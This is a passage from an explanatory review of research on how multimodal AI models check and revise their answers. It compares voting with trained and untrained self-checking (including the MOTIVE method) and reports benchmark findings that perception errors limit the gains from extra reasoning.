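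Wu and colleagues also report that the models sometimes chose better without the image, and take this as a sign that the models don't use it properly when checking. Across both tasks and both numbers of samples, hiding the image raised the score in ten comparisons, lowered it in nine and left it unchanged in one, so the image made no consistent difference. One reason may be that the written solutions already describe what the model saw, so a checker can follow the argument without looking at the image.

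Aha moments, where a model shows signs of backtracking or checking its work, didn't clearly help either. When GPT-4o found one in a chosen answer, that answer was right 28.1% to 65.5% of the time, depending on the model, which is close to the models' overall accuracy on GeoQA. This comparison could hide a real benefit, since a model may backtrack more on hard questions. But few correct answers with aha moments were passed over. When the chosen answer was wrong, one of the other answers was right and contained an aha moment 2.7% to 19.5% of the time.

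### Training a model to decide when to answer again

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a right final answer, which doesn't directly teach a model to recognize a wrong one. *When to Rethink* describes a training method, MOTIVE, that rewards both. The model answers a question and then judges its answer with five fixed prompts that each ask about correctness from a different angle. If the average probability of "yes" is at least 0.5, the loop stops. Otherwise, the model receives its old answer and the five verdicts and tries again, giving at most three answers.

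The right answer is known during training, so the method can push each "yes" probability towards 1 for a right answer and towards 0 for a wrong one. It does the same for the average and adds a small penalty for each retry. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of image questions covering everyday photographs, charts, tables, school science and medical scans.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B |
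|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 55.1% | 60.5% | 56.5% |
| Voting | 55.9% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
| Untrained self-check | 57.5% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 57.5% | 63.4% | 59.0% |
| MOTIVE | 63.1% | 68.6% | 65.2% |

The untrained check gained 2 to 3 points, while the trained one, MOTIVE, gained about 8 to 9. The share of decisions to accept or retry that were correct rose from 68.9% to 77.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with similar rises for the other two models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also improved on the medical questions in SLAKE, from 47.9% to 58.8%.

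It is harder to establish how much of this comes from better checking, because the training also rewards better answers. A version trained only on answers should separate the two effects, but for all three models, its published scores match the untrained scores to two decimal places on all five question sets. Training is very unlikely to leave all 15 scores unchanged, so the row for this version probably repeats the untrained results.

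Self-checking also comes out ahead of voting in the table, the reverse of what Wu and colleagues found. The tasks may explain some of this. Reasoning models write long solutions to geometry problems, which can go wrong in many ways, whereas short answers about photographs vary less, so voting has little to correct. The checks also differ, since MOTIVE and the untrained self-check judge one answer at a time and keep it if it passes, while Wu and colleagues' models had to compare up to eight solutions at once.

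With Qwen2.5-VL-3B and no training, going from one self-written checking question to three lowered accuracy from 51.7% to 50.2% on everyday photographs and from 53.7% to 51.4% on tables. On tables, the model did better with no check at all, scoring 52.8%. Each extra question gives the model another chance to misread the image, and a wrong answer to a checking question can lead it to discard a correct original answer.

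### More reasoning helps less when the model misreads the picture

All of these loops used small open models or old text models. Frontier models already recheck their work as they reason, and users can pay for more of this by raising the reasoning effort, so tests at different effort levels come closest to a repeated loop. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each family started from a question that at least one of five strong models had got wrong in four tries.

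The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on every repeat, they passed only 85.8% of families on average. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. Extra reasoning reduced errors far less on visual questions than on text and symbolic ones.

The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since 316 of the 544 include an image, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Even so, the models went wrong at least about twice as often on questions with images as on those without. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%.

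Extra reasoning helps less when the model has misread an image, because the reasoning starts from that misreading. A model that counts three mugs instead of four can recheck its arithmetic repeatedly and still be wrong. *Lost in Perception* (2026) reports that five models below the frontier carried early misreadings of diagrams through the rest of their solutions to physics and geometry problems. The models solved many of the failed problems once they received a verified description of the diagram. They still failed some, so their reasoning was sometimes wrong too.

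Some of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are intermittent, since the top five models gave right answers in every family at least some of the time. Voting could remove many of those, but not errors repeated on every attempt, such as one shown in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). Asked whether two more books would fit on a library shelf that had visible gaps, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. A vote among all nine answers would be wrong, and using one of these models to check another would probably not help. Elorian, which built the test with Scale AI, picked the examples, so they don't show how common such errors are. The accompanying paper, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), attributes 53% of 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models to perception, 41% to wrong guesses about things the picture only implies,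 and 5% to logic.

Even at high reasoning effort, models also do poorly on tasks that require looking back at a picture repeatedly, such as counting tangled loops. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), six frontier models from the first half of 2026 attempted 85 such problems at their highest effort settings. GPT-5.5 did best, with nine right (about 11%), while three people averaged 96.1%. The published comparison doesn't include lower effort settings, so the extra reasoning may have helped a little.

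Newer models can use software to crop, enlarge and measure an image, which could give them new evidence that another round of reasoning would not. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models such tools for 161 questions about scientific images, and the models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same (60% versus 59%). These are different models, so Claude might have scored lower with fewer calls.
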